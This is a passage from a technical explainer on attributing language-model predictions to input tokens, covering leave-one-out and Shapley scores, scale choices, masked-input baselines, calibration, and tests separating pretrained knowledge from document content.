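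They also let GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, choose the masks and make up its own scoring rule. It received the result of masking each token alone, and could then request 10 to 30 more masks in each of ten rounds. It nearly always used a sensible rule, defining importance as the change in probability, but the correlation between its scores and those from SHAP was at most 0.032. Newer models may do better, but a few lines of code can do this arithmetic exactly, so there is little reason to use a language model for it.

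### When the classifier needs both words

Leave-one-out scores can also be too high. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was not bad" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and 0.50 if the analyst hides "not", "bad" or both. Each word then has a leave-one-out score of 0.40, so the scores add up to 0.80, although hiding both words lowers the probability by only 0.40. The sum counts the same drop twice because hiding either word removes the whole effect of the phrase. The Shapley value gives each word 0.20.

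A real classifier would probably assign a low probability to "bad" on its own. Suppose it gives 0.10 when only "not" is hidden, 0.45 when only "bad" is hidden, and 0.50 when both are. The leave-one-out scores are 0.80 for "not" and 0.45 for "bad", which add up to 1.25, more than a probability can change. The Shapley values are 0.375 and 0.025. "Bad" gets almost nothing because it lowers the probability by 0.40 when it is revealed before "not" and raises it by 0.45 when it is revealed after. A word can therefore have a Shapley value near zero even if it has a large effect in every order.

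Sarpong and Commey use the formula $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ to show how much such results depend on the starting point. The output is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 if either is 0. The inputs share the credit equally if the starting point is $(0, 0)$, but the second input gets all of it if the starting point is $(1, 0)$. In the same way, an analyst who keeps "not" visible throughout will attribute the whole positive effect to "bad".

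To tell redundant words from words that need each other, the analyst can hide them together as well as separately. For two words $a$ and $b$, a useful measure is

$$f(\text{both visible}) - f(\text{only } a) - f(\text{only } b) + f(\text{neither})$$

where the rest of the text stays visible. This gives −0.41 for "loved" and "wonderful", and +0.40 for the first version of "not bad". A negative number means that the words partly replace each other, and a positive one that they work together. The drawback is the cost, since a 200-token text contains 19,900 pairs.

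### A review that survives every deletion

Saturation also occurs in real classifiers. Pham and colleagues gave their BERT-based classifier the review "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" and deleted each of its seven words in turn. The label stayed positive every time, even without "entertaining", and the confidence still rounded to 1.0. On the probability scale, every word in this review has a leave-one-out score of about zero.

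Deleting one word at a time cannot show whether several words are each enough for a positive label or whether the classifier would label almost any short text positive. Hiding several words together would help distinguish these cases, as would checking the prediction on a fully masked input.

Some predictions are not saturated like this. Another of their classifiers predicted whether "Two women having drinks and smoking cigarettes at the bar" implies "Two women are at a bar". Of 18 single-token deletions, only deleting "women" from the first sentence changed the label, so that the classifier no longer predicted that the first sentence implied the second. Deleting "bar" from the second sentence kept the label but lowered its probability from 0.99 to 0.54. Leave-one-out works well here because nothing else in the text can replace these words.

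### Probability, log-probability or logit?

Part of the saturation comes from the scale. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so there is little room for change near the top. Log-odds, computed here with the natural logarithm, have no upper limit. The invented review gives these results on three scales:

| Scale | Leave-one-out, each word | Hiding both words | Shapley value, each word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
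| Probability | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.215 |
| Log-probability | 0.010 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Log-odds | 0.42 | 3.69 | 1.85 |

Together, the two leave-one-out scores account for 5% of the effect of hiding both words when measured in probability, and 23% when measured in log-odds. Pham and colleagues computed their leave-one-out scores in log-odds, which can show differences between probabilities that all round to 1.0. For example, 0.9999 and 0.9996 differ by 1.4 in log-odds.

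In a classifier with two labels, the choice of scale changes the gaps between leave-one-out scores but not their order, because each score compares the same full output with one other output. LIME and Shapley scores average over many masked inputs, so their order can change. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found a different ranking of the most important features when it converted Shapley values from log-odds to probabilities. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines simple models that add up the effects of their features on the log-odds scale. On that scale, a feature's Shapley value depends only on the feature itself, but on the probability scale it also depends on the other features.

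"Logit" can mean either the log-odds or the raw number that the network computes for one label before the softmax. Suppose the raw numbers are 3 for "positive" and 1 for "negative", and hiding a word changes them to 2.5 and −1. The raw number for "positive" has fallen, so the hidden word seems to support that label, but the probability of "positive" has risen from 0.88 to 0.97 because the number for "negative" fell further. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating their logits from the probabilities.

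When a method averages over several replacements, the score also depends on whether it averages before or after converting probabilities to log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example with two equally likely outputs whose log-odds are 0 and 4. The average of the log-odds is 2, but averaging the probabilities first and then converting to log-odds gives 1.05. Kim and colleagues' input marginalization averages the probabilities first.

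For models that write text, log-probability is the natural choice. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes AttriBoT, a leave-one-out method for language models, in these terms:

$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, X)$$

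where $Y$ is the response, $X$ the question, $C$ the supplied context and $c_i$ one part of it. Responses of different lengths are hard to compare this way, since a long response has more tokens whose probability can change.

### Cheaper scores for long inputs

Leave-one-out alone would take 10,001 runs for a prompt with 10,000 tokens. The simplest way to reduce this is to score sentences or paragraphs instead of tokens. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) summarizes AttriBoT's three further tricks as caching, hierarchical attribution and proxy models. In a model that reads from left to right, hiding a token doesn't affect the computations for earlier ones, so caching lets the program reuse them. Hierarchical attribution scores large sections first, then scores smaller parts of only the sections that matter. A proxy is a smaller model used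 in place of the large one.

The hierarchical search can miss a fact that two sections both state, because each section may score near zero and the search will then skip both.

Liaw and colleagues propose a different method, in which the number of runs doesn't grow with the length of the input. They give every token a masking value from 0 to 1 that reduces the attention it receives in every layer. At 0 the token is fully visible, and at 1 the other tokens cannot attend to it. The leave-one-out score then measures the effect of raising one token's value from 0 to 1.

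A single backward pass through the network shows how the output responds to a tiny turn of each dial. This slope is often a poor guide to a full turn, so the method also needs the curvature and higher-order terms. There are far too many of these to compute one by one. The method therefore turns all the dials together in random directions and combines the responses so that the contributions of other tokens cancel out on average. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of runs is proportional to

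$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

This holds only if the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, a condition the paper calls stability. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can do fundamentally better.

The amount of computation saved depends on how small an effect the analyst wants to detect. For an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 215 runs, before multiplying by a constant, and each run takes more computation than an ordinary one because it also computes derivatives. The method should therefore save computation mainly on very long inputs. In a small experiment, Llama-3.2-1B answered a question about 12 short passages, and Liaw and colleagues note that 12 ordinary runs might have been faster. They also computed an exact score for the passage containing the answer and estimated only the other 11. Even a perfect estimate would not solve saturation,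 because "loved" would still score 0.01.

DeltaTrace, by Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, instead divides up the total change. It needs two forward runs and one pass backward through the network. The first run computes the log-probability of a fixed response with the original prompt. The second does the same after replacing all the tokens under study with the end-of-sequence token. The backward pass distributes the difference, $\Delta F$, over the tokens so that their scores satisfy

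$$\sum_i A_i = \Delta F$$

A token with a positive score supports the response, and one with a negative score opposes it. The scores are additive, so a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

Ordinary backpropagation would not give scores with this property, because it uses the slope at the original input. In the invented review, the log-odds fall from 3.89 to 0.20 when both words are hidden. The slope of the probability at 3.89 is 0.02, which would give a drop in probability of 0.07 instead of the actual 0.43. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two end points, which gives the full 0.43. When the network multiplies two quantities that both change, such as attention weights and values, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them. For $x_1 x_2$, each input gets one half, which matches its Shapley value, but over a whole network the scores can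 differ from Shapley values.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 retrieval and reasoning examples with the language model Qwen3-8B. In tasks that required following a chain of variable assignments through a text, DeltaTrace's highest-scoring tokens included 88% of the relevant ones, compared with 77% for FlashTrace, an earlier method. The advantage was smaller when a question asked for eight facts at once. DeltaTrace found 14% of the evidence and FlashTrace 8%, but this test was hard because each method could select only 10% of the input tokens. In a comparison on 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and FlashTrace took 12.2.

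DeltaTrace also had the best results in 10 of 13 deletion tests. These results are weaker evidence because the tests hid tokens by replacing them with the same end-of-sequence token that the method uses as its reference. A correct total also doesn't guarantee that the total is divided correctly among the tokens. For example, scores of 0.43 for "loved" and 0 for "wonderful" would add up to the right number too.

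## What does the prediction on a fully masked input show?

If the analyst masks every word of a review, the classifier still returns a probability for each label. This is the baseline prediction. Even an analyst who only wants token scores needs to know it, because those scores have to account for the difference between the baseline and the prediction on the full review.

Shapley values show this most clearly, since they add up to the full prediction minus the baseline prediction. Every order of revealing the words runs from one to the other, and averaging over orders doesn't change the total:

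$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_\varnothing)$$

where $x_\varnothing$ is the text with every content token hidden. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves the same identity by counting. The output on each partly masked text enters the sum with positive and negative weights that cancel, which leaves only the two ends.

For "Anna loved this wonderful film", the prediction is 0.98 on the full text and 0.55 on the fully masked baseline, and the two scores of 0.215 add up to the difference. If the baseline were 0.95, the scores would add up to only 0.03. If it were 0.99, they would add up to −0.01, as if this clearly positive review contained slight evidence against the positive label.

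*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, writes the output as a constant $\phi_0$ plus the sum of the scores. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), $\phi_0$ is usually either the model's average output or its output on a chosen input such as an empty string. A classifier might average 0.80 over real reviews but give an empty one 0.55, so the scores for the same text would add up to a different total depending on which $\phi_0$ is used. Sarpong and Commey point out that the conditions that single out the Shapley value do not determine which one to use.

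### Nothing identifies the item

Texts with the same number of tokens get the same baseline prediction. For example, if each word is one token, "Anna and Omar loved the film" and "Nobody in the cast can act" both become six mask tokens between the same special tokens, so the classifier gives them the same output. Masking every word does not show that this prediction is the model's pretrained knowledge.

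BERT may have learned in pretraining that Omar is a famous director, and the classifier may use this whenever the name appears. The prediction on a fully masked input cannot reveal such knowledge, because the hidden name can't trigger it and the output is the same for every six-word text. To look for such knowledge, the analyst has to leave the name visible and hide other information.

### What can still move the output

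Suppose 80% of the reviews used in fine-tuning were positive. A classifier that had to give every text the same answer would minimize its training loss by predicting positive with probability 0.80. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) call this the optimal constant solution in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that networks' predictions tend to move towards it as inputs become less like the training data. Seven of their eight datasets contained images and one contained Amazon reviews, for which they used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

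The drift seems to come from bias terms, which are constants that a network's layers add regardless of the input. In the image networks that Kang and colleagues examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants dominated. On their own, the constants gave roughly the class frequencies. Networks with layer normalization, which transformers also use, showed the same trend.

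Class frequencies are therefore only a reasonable first guess for the output on a fully masked text. A row of 200 mask tokens is much stranger than the unfamiliar Amazon reviews, which were ordinary reviews by other users, selected because the classifier got them wrong.

An unusual input can also resemble evidence for a particular prediction. Kang and colleagues found that a network for estimating age from photographs predicted higher ages when they added speckled noise, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. When Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random halves of photographs, an image classifier's predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". They named such shifts missingness bias in their paper *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*.

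Zeros are not inherently neutral either. If the output layer receives a vector of zeros, its output is the softmax of its bias terms. With bias terms of 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is 0.73. Jain and colleagues mention bias terms as one reason black pixels are an arbitrary way to represent missing parts of an image.

A fully masked input also keeps the original's length, unless the analyst deletes the tokens. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that language models can learn to associate labels with input length from the labelled examples in a prompt. If unhappy customers write longer reviews, a classifier may give 300 mask tokens a lower probability of being positive than it gives 10. The prediction can also depend on which special token replaces the original ones.

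### Two standards for a neutral baseline

Berman and colleagues require a nearly uniform output for empty and fully masked DNA sequences, because an input without content should not lead to a classification. Their classifier sorts sequences into four superkingdoms (archaea, bacteria, eukaryotes and viruses), so each should get a probability of about 25%.

Research on missingness bias uses a different standard, which is that masking should leave the frequencies of the predicted classes as they were on the unmasked data. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure departures from this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match:

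$$D_{KL}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\text{Class}(f(x'))\ \Big\|\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Class}(f(x))\Big)$$

Here $\text{Class}(f(x))$ is the predicted label, written as a vector with 1 for that label and 0 for the others. The first average is over masked inputs $x'$ and the second is over unmasked inputs $x$.

Sridhar and colleagues masked at most 90% of the words in a text. Their formula does not work well at 100%, because every fully masked text of the same length gets the same label. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of unmasked reviews positive and gives fully masked ones a 0.80 probability of being positive. It would label all the masked reviews positive and get a divergence of 0.22, even though that probability matches the class frequencies exactly. For full masking, comparing average probabilities is better than comparing labels.

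The uniform baseline and the class-frequency baseline are the same when all classes are equally common. They differ in the data of Berman and colleagues, where about 50% of the sequences come from eukaryotes, 35% from bacteria, 10% from archaea and 4% from viruses. If the classifier is 99% sure that a sequence comes from a virus, the token scores add up to 0.74 with the uniform baseline and 0.95 with the class-frequency baseline. If it is 99% sure of a eukaryote, the totals are 0.74 and 0.49.

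Class frequencies are the better standard when the training data resemble the data the model will receive. If 10% of the messages in a mailbox are spam, a spam filter should give an empty message a spam probability of about 10%, not 50%.

A uniform output makes more sense when the class frequencies only reflect how the data was collected. Half the sequences in a dataset may come from eukaryotes even if a new sample contains hardly any. A uniform output also suits the method of Berman and colleagues, who train a second network to choose masks and reward it when hiding the important tokens makes the classifier's output uniform. If the classifier stayed confident on a fully masked sequence, the second network could not earn that reward by hiding more tokens.

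One weakness of the uniform standard is that it depends on how the labels are divided. The same DNA classifier also assigns each sequence to one of 55 phyla and one of 1,878 genera. If every genus were equally likely, a superkingdom with many genera would be more likely than one with few. Uniform predictions for both genera and superkingdoms would therefore be inconsistent. Class frequencies avoid this problem because a superkingdom's frequency is the sum of the frequencies of its genera.

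### Why averaging over all tokens causes trouble

The classifier that Berman and colleagues wanted to explain did not at first meet their own standard, because its output was not uniform for an empty sequence or a fully masked one. It uses mean pooling after a 50-million-parameter version of Nucleotide Transformer, a model pretrained on DNA, which reads 1,500 bases as 250 tokens.

Full masking multiplied the 250 embeddings by zero, but the vectors at those positions may not stay at zero, because later layers can add bias terms and other constants. The output layer then processes the average of the resulting vectors as it would any other average.

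The second mask that Berman and colleagues apply just before averaging sets these vectors back to zero. In the notation used earlier for mean pooling, with $g_t$ for the masking value of token $t$ (0 for hidden, 1 for visible), this amounts to

$$z = \frac{\sum_t m_t\, g_t\, h_t}{\sum_t m_t}$$

If every $g_t$ is 0, then $z$ is a vector of zeros, so the output depends only on the output layer's bias terms and no longer on the length of the sequence. The output is uniform only if those bias terms are about equal, and training on classes of unequal size may make them favor the more common classes. Berman and colleagues give no probabilities from before or after the fix, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

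The second mask can also shrink the average even when the tokens it hides are irrelevant. If it hides half of the 250 tokens and the program still divides by 250, the average falls by about half. With two labels and no bias terms, this would lower a probability of 0.98 to about 0.88.

A CLS classifier needs no second mask, but its CLS vector still receives information from the hidden positions through attention, and bias terms still affect the vector. An analyst should therefore check this classifier's baseline prediction too.

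### Content-free inputs for prompted models

A large language model can classify text without fine-tuning, using a prompt that contains a few labelled examples followed by the new text. The equivalent of full masking is to replace only the new text and keep the rest of the prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. After one negative and one positive example, they entered "N/A" in place of a review, and GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

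They found three causes of such biases. GPT-3 favored labels that were common in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its pretraining data. In a task with 14 equally common topics, for example, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The output on a content-free input can therefore show an effect of pretraining, but only a preference for certain label words.

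A prompt can strongly bias a model's prediction even without labelled examples. *Towards Informative Few-Shot Prompt with Maximum Information Gain for In-Context Learning* (2023) used only a template and a content-free input, and the model gave the positive label a probability of over 90%.

Zhao and colleagues corrected for the bias by dividing each label's probability by its probability on the content-free input, a procedure called contextual calibration. For example, if GPT-3 gives a review a 60% probability of being positive, "Positive" scores 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and "Negative" scores 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the prediction changes to "Negative". The procedure uses the uniform standard, since it makes both labels score the same on "N/A". It raised GPT-3's average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, depending on the task.

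The choice of content-free input affected the results. With one labelled example in the prompt, accuracy on film reviews was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% after calibration with "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters.

Later work found that "N/A" is not free of content in some tasks. When the model has to judge whether one text follows from another or answers it, two "N/A" texts match, and *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that this biases the model towards saying that one follows from the other. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts, as many as an average text contains, and averages the output over several draws. These inputs match the length and vocabulary of real ones, but they are still unusual texts. *Batch Calibration* instead uses the model's average output on a batch of real texts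 as the reference.

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, compared these corrections on models that gave nearly every text the same label. They tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and 20 pairs of label words. When the labels were "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" almost regardless of the text. With eight examples in the prompt, 45 of 86 combinations of model and label pair had this problem:

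| Reference for the correction | Balance restored, out of 45 |
| --- | --- |
| "N/A" and similar strings | 16 |
| Random words from the task | 16 |
| Average over the test texts | 45 |

The third result is less impressive than it looks, because the test set contained equal numbers of each class and subtracting the average log-odds tends to assign about half the texts to each class. The recovery of accuracy in 36 of the 45 cases is better evidence that the correction works.

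In the 38 most extreme cases, Guo and Yuan compared the model's bias on content-free inputs with its average bias on real texts, both in log-odds. In 18 of these cases, the bias on content-free inputs was less than 55% of the average bias on real texts, and contextual calibration fixed none of the 18. The content-free inputs had revealed only part of a bias that affected every real text. A prediction near 50% on a fully masked input is therefore weak evidence that a model treats the labels evenly on real inputs.

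### Controls

An analyst can test several of these influences separately. To test length, the analyst can run the classifier on 10, 50 and 200 mask tokens. If the output changes, the baseline for a given text should be the same length as that text. Repeating the runs with padding tokens, unknown-word tokens and an empty text shows how much the output depends on the choice of special token.

To find out what class frequencies alone would produce, the analyst can count the labels or train a null model. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same labels, but replace every input with an empty string. The copy can learn only how common each label is. They then measure how much a text $x$ helps the model predict its correct label $y$:

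$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

where $g$ is the null model and $g'$ the ordinary classifier. If 80% of reviews are positive and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.98, a positive review provides 0.29 bits of information and a negative one 2.29 bits. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts this to prompted models by removing the texts from the examples and keeping their labels.

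The null model was trained on empty inputs, so its output is not a reaction to unfamiliar input. But it is a separate network, so its output cannot replace the baseline prediction of the classifier the analyst wants to explain. It is more useful for comparison. If the classifier gives a fully masked text 0.40 and the null model gives 0.80, class frequencies alone cannot explain the classifier's output.

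To test whether pretraining contributes to the baseline prediction, the analyst can train a network of the same design from random weights on the same labelled examples. If both networks give similar baseline predictions, pretraining isn't needed to explain them. If the predictions differ, pretraining has probably affected how the model responds to an input without words, but that effect is not knowledge about any item.

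Part of the difference may come from the mask token. BERT learned an embedding for it in pretraining, but a network trained only on unmasked reviews keeps an essentially random one. It would therefore help to train several such networks from different random weights and compare them on an empty text as well, since it contains no mask tokens.

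## Can masking separate pretrained knowledge from input content?

Analysts can mask a whole source to look for pretrained knowledge, which a fully masked input cannot reveal. The results can suggest that a model used such knowledge, but confirming it requires more evidence. If the answer stays the same when an analyst hides the document but keeps the question, it may have come from pretrained knowledge. If the answer changes when the analyst hides the names but keeps the text around them, the model may have relied on what it knew about those names.

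### Summaries without the document

Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, used whole-source masking on BART, a transformer that reads a document and then writes a summary one token at a time. Once BART had written a summary, they went through it again and predicted each token in four ways, always with the summary's earlier words visible:

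| Configuration | Weights | Visible part of the document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $LM_\varnothing$ | After pretraining only | None |
| $S_\varnothing$ | After fine-tuning on summaries | None |
| $S_{part}$ | After fine-tuning on summaries | Some sentences or passages |
| $S_{full}$ | After fine-tuning on summaries | All of it |

Each configuration gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Xu and Durrett measured how far apart two such lists of probabilities are with the L1 distance:

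$$D(P,Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ in the two lists. The distance is 0 if the lists are identical and 2 if they have no possible token in common. Half the distance is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one list into the other, so a distance of 0.5 means that a quarter of it would have to move. They found the Kullback–Leibler divergence too unstable for such a large vocabulary.

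They then sorted the tokens by how closely each of the two configurations without a document matched the full model. For XSum, a dataset of news articles with very short summaries, they got these shares:

| Region | Distance from $LM_\varnothing$ to $S_{full}$ | Distance from $S_\varnothing$ to $S_{full}$ | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context-dependent | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 69.6% |
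| Language-model-like | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 17.6% |
| Traced to pretraining | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 2.5% |
| Traced to fine-tuning | 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 2.1% |

The other 8% or so fell into gaps between the regions. Xu and Durrett chose the boundaries by inspection, but they report that the exact values hardly matter because many tokens lie near the corners or edges of the range.

One article was about a London mayoral election, and its summary mentions "Labour's Sadiq Khan". BART could predict "Khan" after "Sadiq" without the article, but it needed the article to predict "Cameron" after "David". However, BART had probably taken "Sadiq" from the article, and that word was still visible in the summary when the article was hidden. The prediction of "Khan" therefore doesn't show that pretraining put him in the summary. Even if every person in a summary came from the article, their surnames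 could still look like pretrained knowledge.

Xu and Durrett call a partial input a "sufficient (but perhaps not necessary)" explanation if it nearly reproduces the full model's prediction. They acknowledge that the full model might be doing something different internally.

The "pretraining" region is harder to defend. In an example from another news dataset, the summary began "Danny Welbeck was named man of the". The pretrained model gave "match" a probability of 0.99. The fine-tuned model predicted "year" without the article and "match" with it, each with a probability of 0.99. Xu and Durrett attribute such cases to memorized pretraining data. But the article contained the phrase "man of the match", and hiding that phrase changed the fine-tuned model's prediction. The pretrained model's success shows that the word was easy to guess, but doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model guessed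 it without using the article.

Comparing $S_\varnothing$ with $S_{full}$ is more informative because both use the same weights. In that comparison, hiding the article changed the prediction by at least 0.5 for at least 72% of tokens and by less than 0.5 for at least 20%.

### Names and context in relation extraction

For classifiers, the best-studied case is relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them, such as "founded by" for SpaceX and Elon Musk. The model can use information from both the names and the surrounding context.

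Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, trained and tested BERT on several versions of TACRED, a dataset with 106,264 examples and 42 relations. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted relations that are correct with the share of true relations that the model finds:

| Input | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Context and names | 0.683 |
| Context, with each name replaced by its type, such as "person" | 0.686 |
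| Context only | 0.570 |
| Names only | 0.466 |
| Types only | 0.277 |

Hiding the names lowers BERT's score by 0.113, and showing only their types recovers the whole drop. On this dataset, a name seems to help mainly by showing that it belongs to a person, a company or a place. A mask that also hides the type therefore exaggerates how much BERT's predictions depend on pretrained knowledge about the particular person, company or place.

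The model also learned some misleading associations with names during fine-tuning. In the training examples, "Washington" occurred only with the relation for a state of residence, and the model gave that label to a sentence about someone who was born there. Not every effect of a name can therefore be attributed to pretraining.

Peng and colleagues also examined a sample of errors that appeared only when the names were missing. In 42% of them, the sentence still expressed the relation clearly and the model misread it. In 31%, even a person could not have identified the relation, and in 27% the sentence had become ambiguous, for example between a country and a state. So in more than half of the errors, masking had removed information that anyone would need.

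*More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020), a review of the field, reports that models given only names sometimes outperform models given only context. However, such scores come from separate models, each trained on a reduced input. A model that never receives context has to rely on the names, and may use them quite differently from a model that receives both.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this on a related task. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A RoBERTa transformer that received only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for one that received both. Many researchers had taken such results as a sign that the full model ignored the premise.

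Srikanth and Rudinger selected examples that a model could get right without using the premise, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. They changed the premise so that she was in the Sahara instead of a green field. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answers. The full model got about 73% of the 300 edited examples from this dataset right. Its accuracy ranged from 42% to 90% depending on the old and new labels, and was lowest when the label changed from "neither" to "implies".

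*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated this kind of test on more tasks and datasets and found that some full models rely on one part of the input. The result depends on the task and the data, so the analyst has to test the model itself instead of a substitute trained on half the input.

In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) tested LUKE, a strong relation extraction model. They first masked the context and kept the names, and LUKE still predicted the correct relation in more than 70% of the examples. They then kept the context and replaced the names with others of the same type, drawn from about 900,000 people and 25,000 organizations. LUKE's F1 score fell from 72.7 to 45.0, a 38% drop, although the paper gives it as 44%.

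Swapping names has the advantage over masking of leaving a normal sentence. But Wang and colleagues kept swapping until LUKE answered incorrectly, up to 200 times, so the drop is close to a worst case. A single random swap would cause a smaller drop. Part of the effect may also come from the new names, as with any replacement.

### When hiding names also hides evidence

Financial researchers have a practical reason to separate pretrained knowledge from input content. When a language model predicts from an old company report whether the company will get into trouble, the prediction may reflect training data about what happened later. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, and a common remedy is to anonymize the report. Some researchers have interpreted the gap between predictions from the original and anonymized text as an upper limit on the bias.

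Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, examined this gap using 2,488 transcripts of calls between companies and investors. GPT-4o-mini could not have learned about these calls or what followed them in training, because they all took place after its training data ended in October 2023. The model estimated from each transcript how likely the rating agency S&P was to lower the company's credit rating within a year. The researchers anonymized the transcripts in two ways. In the first, a small model replaced names, numbers, dates and similar items with placeholders. In the second, GPT-4o-mini masked these items and, if the company was still recognizable, also paraphrased the text.

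With the original text, the actual probability of a downgrade rose 6.1 points for each standard deviation increase in the model's score. With the two anonymized versions, it rose only 4.7 and 4.9 points. GPT-4o-mini could not have remembered these downgrades, so anonymization must have removed useful evidence. When the first method left only the numbers and dates in place, or only the names of people and organizations, the increase was 5.8 points. Keeping only the places or only the remaining items recovered much less of the difference.

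Wu and colleagues illustrate the loss with a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. For a struggling retailer this is probably bad news, but for a profitable technology company it may be a sign of good cost control. After anonymization, both announcements become the same sentence about an unnamed company and an unknown number of employees.

The example also shows that their experiment does not separate input content from pretrained knowledge. Pretraining could not have taught the model about the later downgrades, but it could have taught it that the company was a struggling retailer. A company's name is part of the input, and it also gives the model access to whatever the weights contain about that company. Hiding the name removes both the input content and this access, so the size of the drop does not show how much each contributed.

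Wu and colleagues also asked the model to rate ten risk factors and quote a passage supporting each rating. After anonymization, it often quoted a different passage, and even when it quoted the same one, it often gave a different rating. The researchers attribute about 59% of the lost predictive power to changed ratings of the same passages and about 41% to the changed choice of passages. The quotations are the model's account of its evidence, which may not be faithful. Still, the result suggests that hiding a name also affects how the model interprets the remaining sentences.

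### What a changed or unchanged answer means

If hiding a document changes the answer, the document influenced the answer, unless the change is an artifact of the masking. For example, the model may react to the unusual prompt, which now refers to a missing text. Replacing the document with an unrelated one of the same length is a useful check for this. A changed answer does not rule out a role for pretrained knowledge, because the model needs that knowledge to understand the document.

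An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because it may come from the weights or from what the analyst left visible. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer choices from multiple-choice questions. All 12 did much better than chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a set of school science questions.

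In their written reasoning, the models often guessed the missing question and then answered it. For the science questions, these guesses matched the original in 83% of the cases where the final answer was right and 9% of those where it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had memorized some of the questions. Similarly, anonymizing a text does not always prevent a model from identifying its subject. After the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two methods, GPT-4o-mini could still identify 67% of the companies, compared with 9% after the other.

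Even if nothing leaks, the document may have supplied the answer. Take a model that answers a question about the capital of Hungary, with a document that names Budapest. The invented numbers below are the probabilities of "Budapest" for two versions of the model:

| | Weights contain the fact | Weights do not contain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document visible | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Document hidden | 0.97 | 0.02 |

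A masking test on one model compares the two numbers in one column. For the first version, hiding the document lowers the probability by only 0.02. That version may still have taken the answer from the document, because the document and the weights are each enough to produce it. "Loved" and "wonderful" were redundant in the same way, but both of those sources were in the input.

With two words, the analyst can hide both. The weights do not allow this, as the formula for the document's score shows:

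$$a_{doc} = f_\theta(q, d) - f_\theta(q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $d$ is the document and $\theta$ is the model's weights, which are the same in both terms. Deleting the sentence about Budapest from the prompt does not undo the effect of similar sentences in the training data, whichever mask token is used. To fill in the right-hand column, the analyst needs a second model with different weights.

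With all four numbers, one could compute Shapley values of 0.49 for the document and 0.48 for the weights. These values would divide credit fairly between two sources that can replace each other, but they would not show which source the model had used in a particular run.

### Adding knowledge by fine-tuning

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller produced such a second model for each of three open language models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, by fine-tuning a copy on a collection of cybersecurity texts. The copies learned a lot from these texts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without any supporting text rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for the Llama model and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

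Trinh and colleagues' test set contains 1,987 questions, each with six segments of supporting text. Three segments come from the fine-tuning texts and three from a separate collection that was not used in fine-tuning. GPT-4o helped select the most relevant passages and joined them, in shuffled order, into one document with labelled segments. The researchers could score the same segments in the original model and in the fine-tuned copy.

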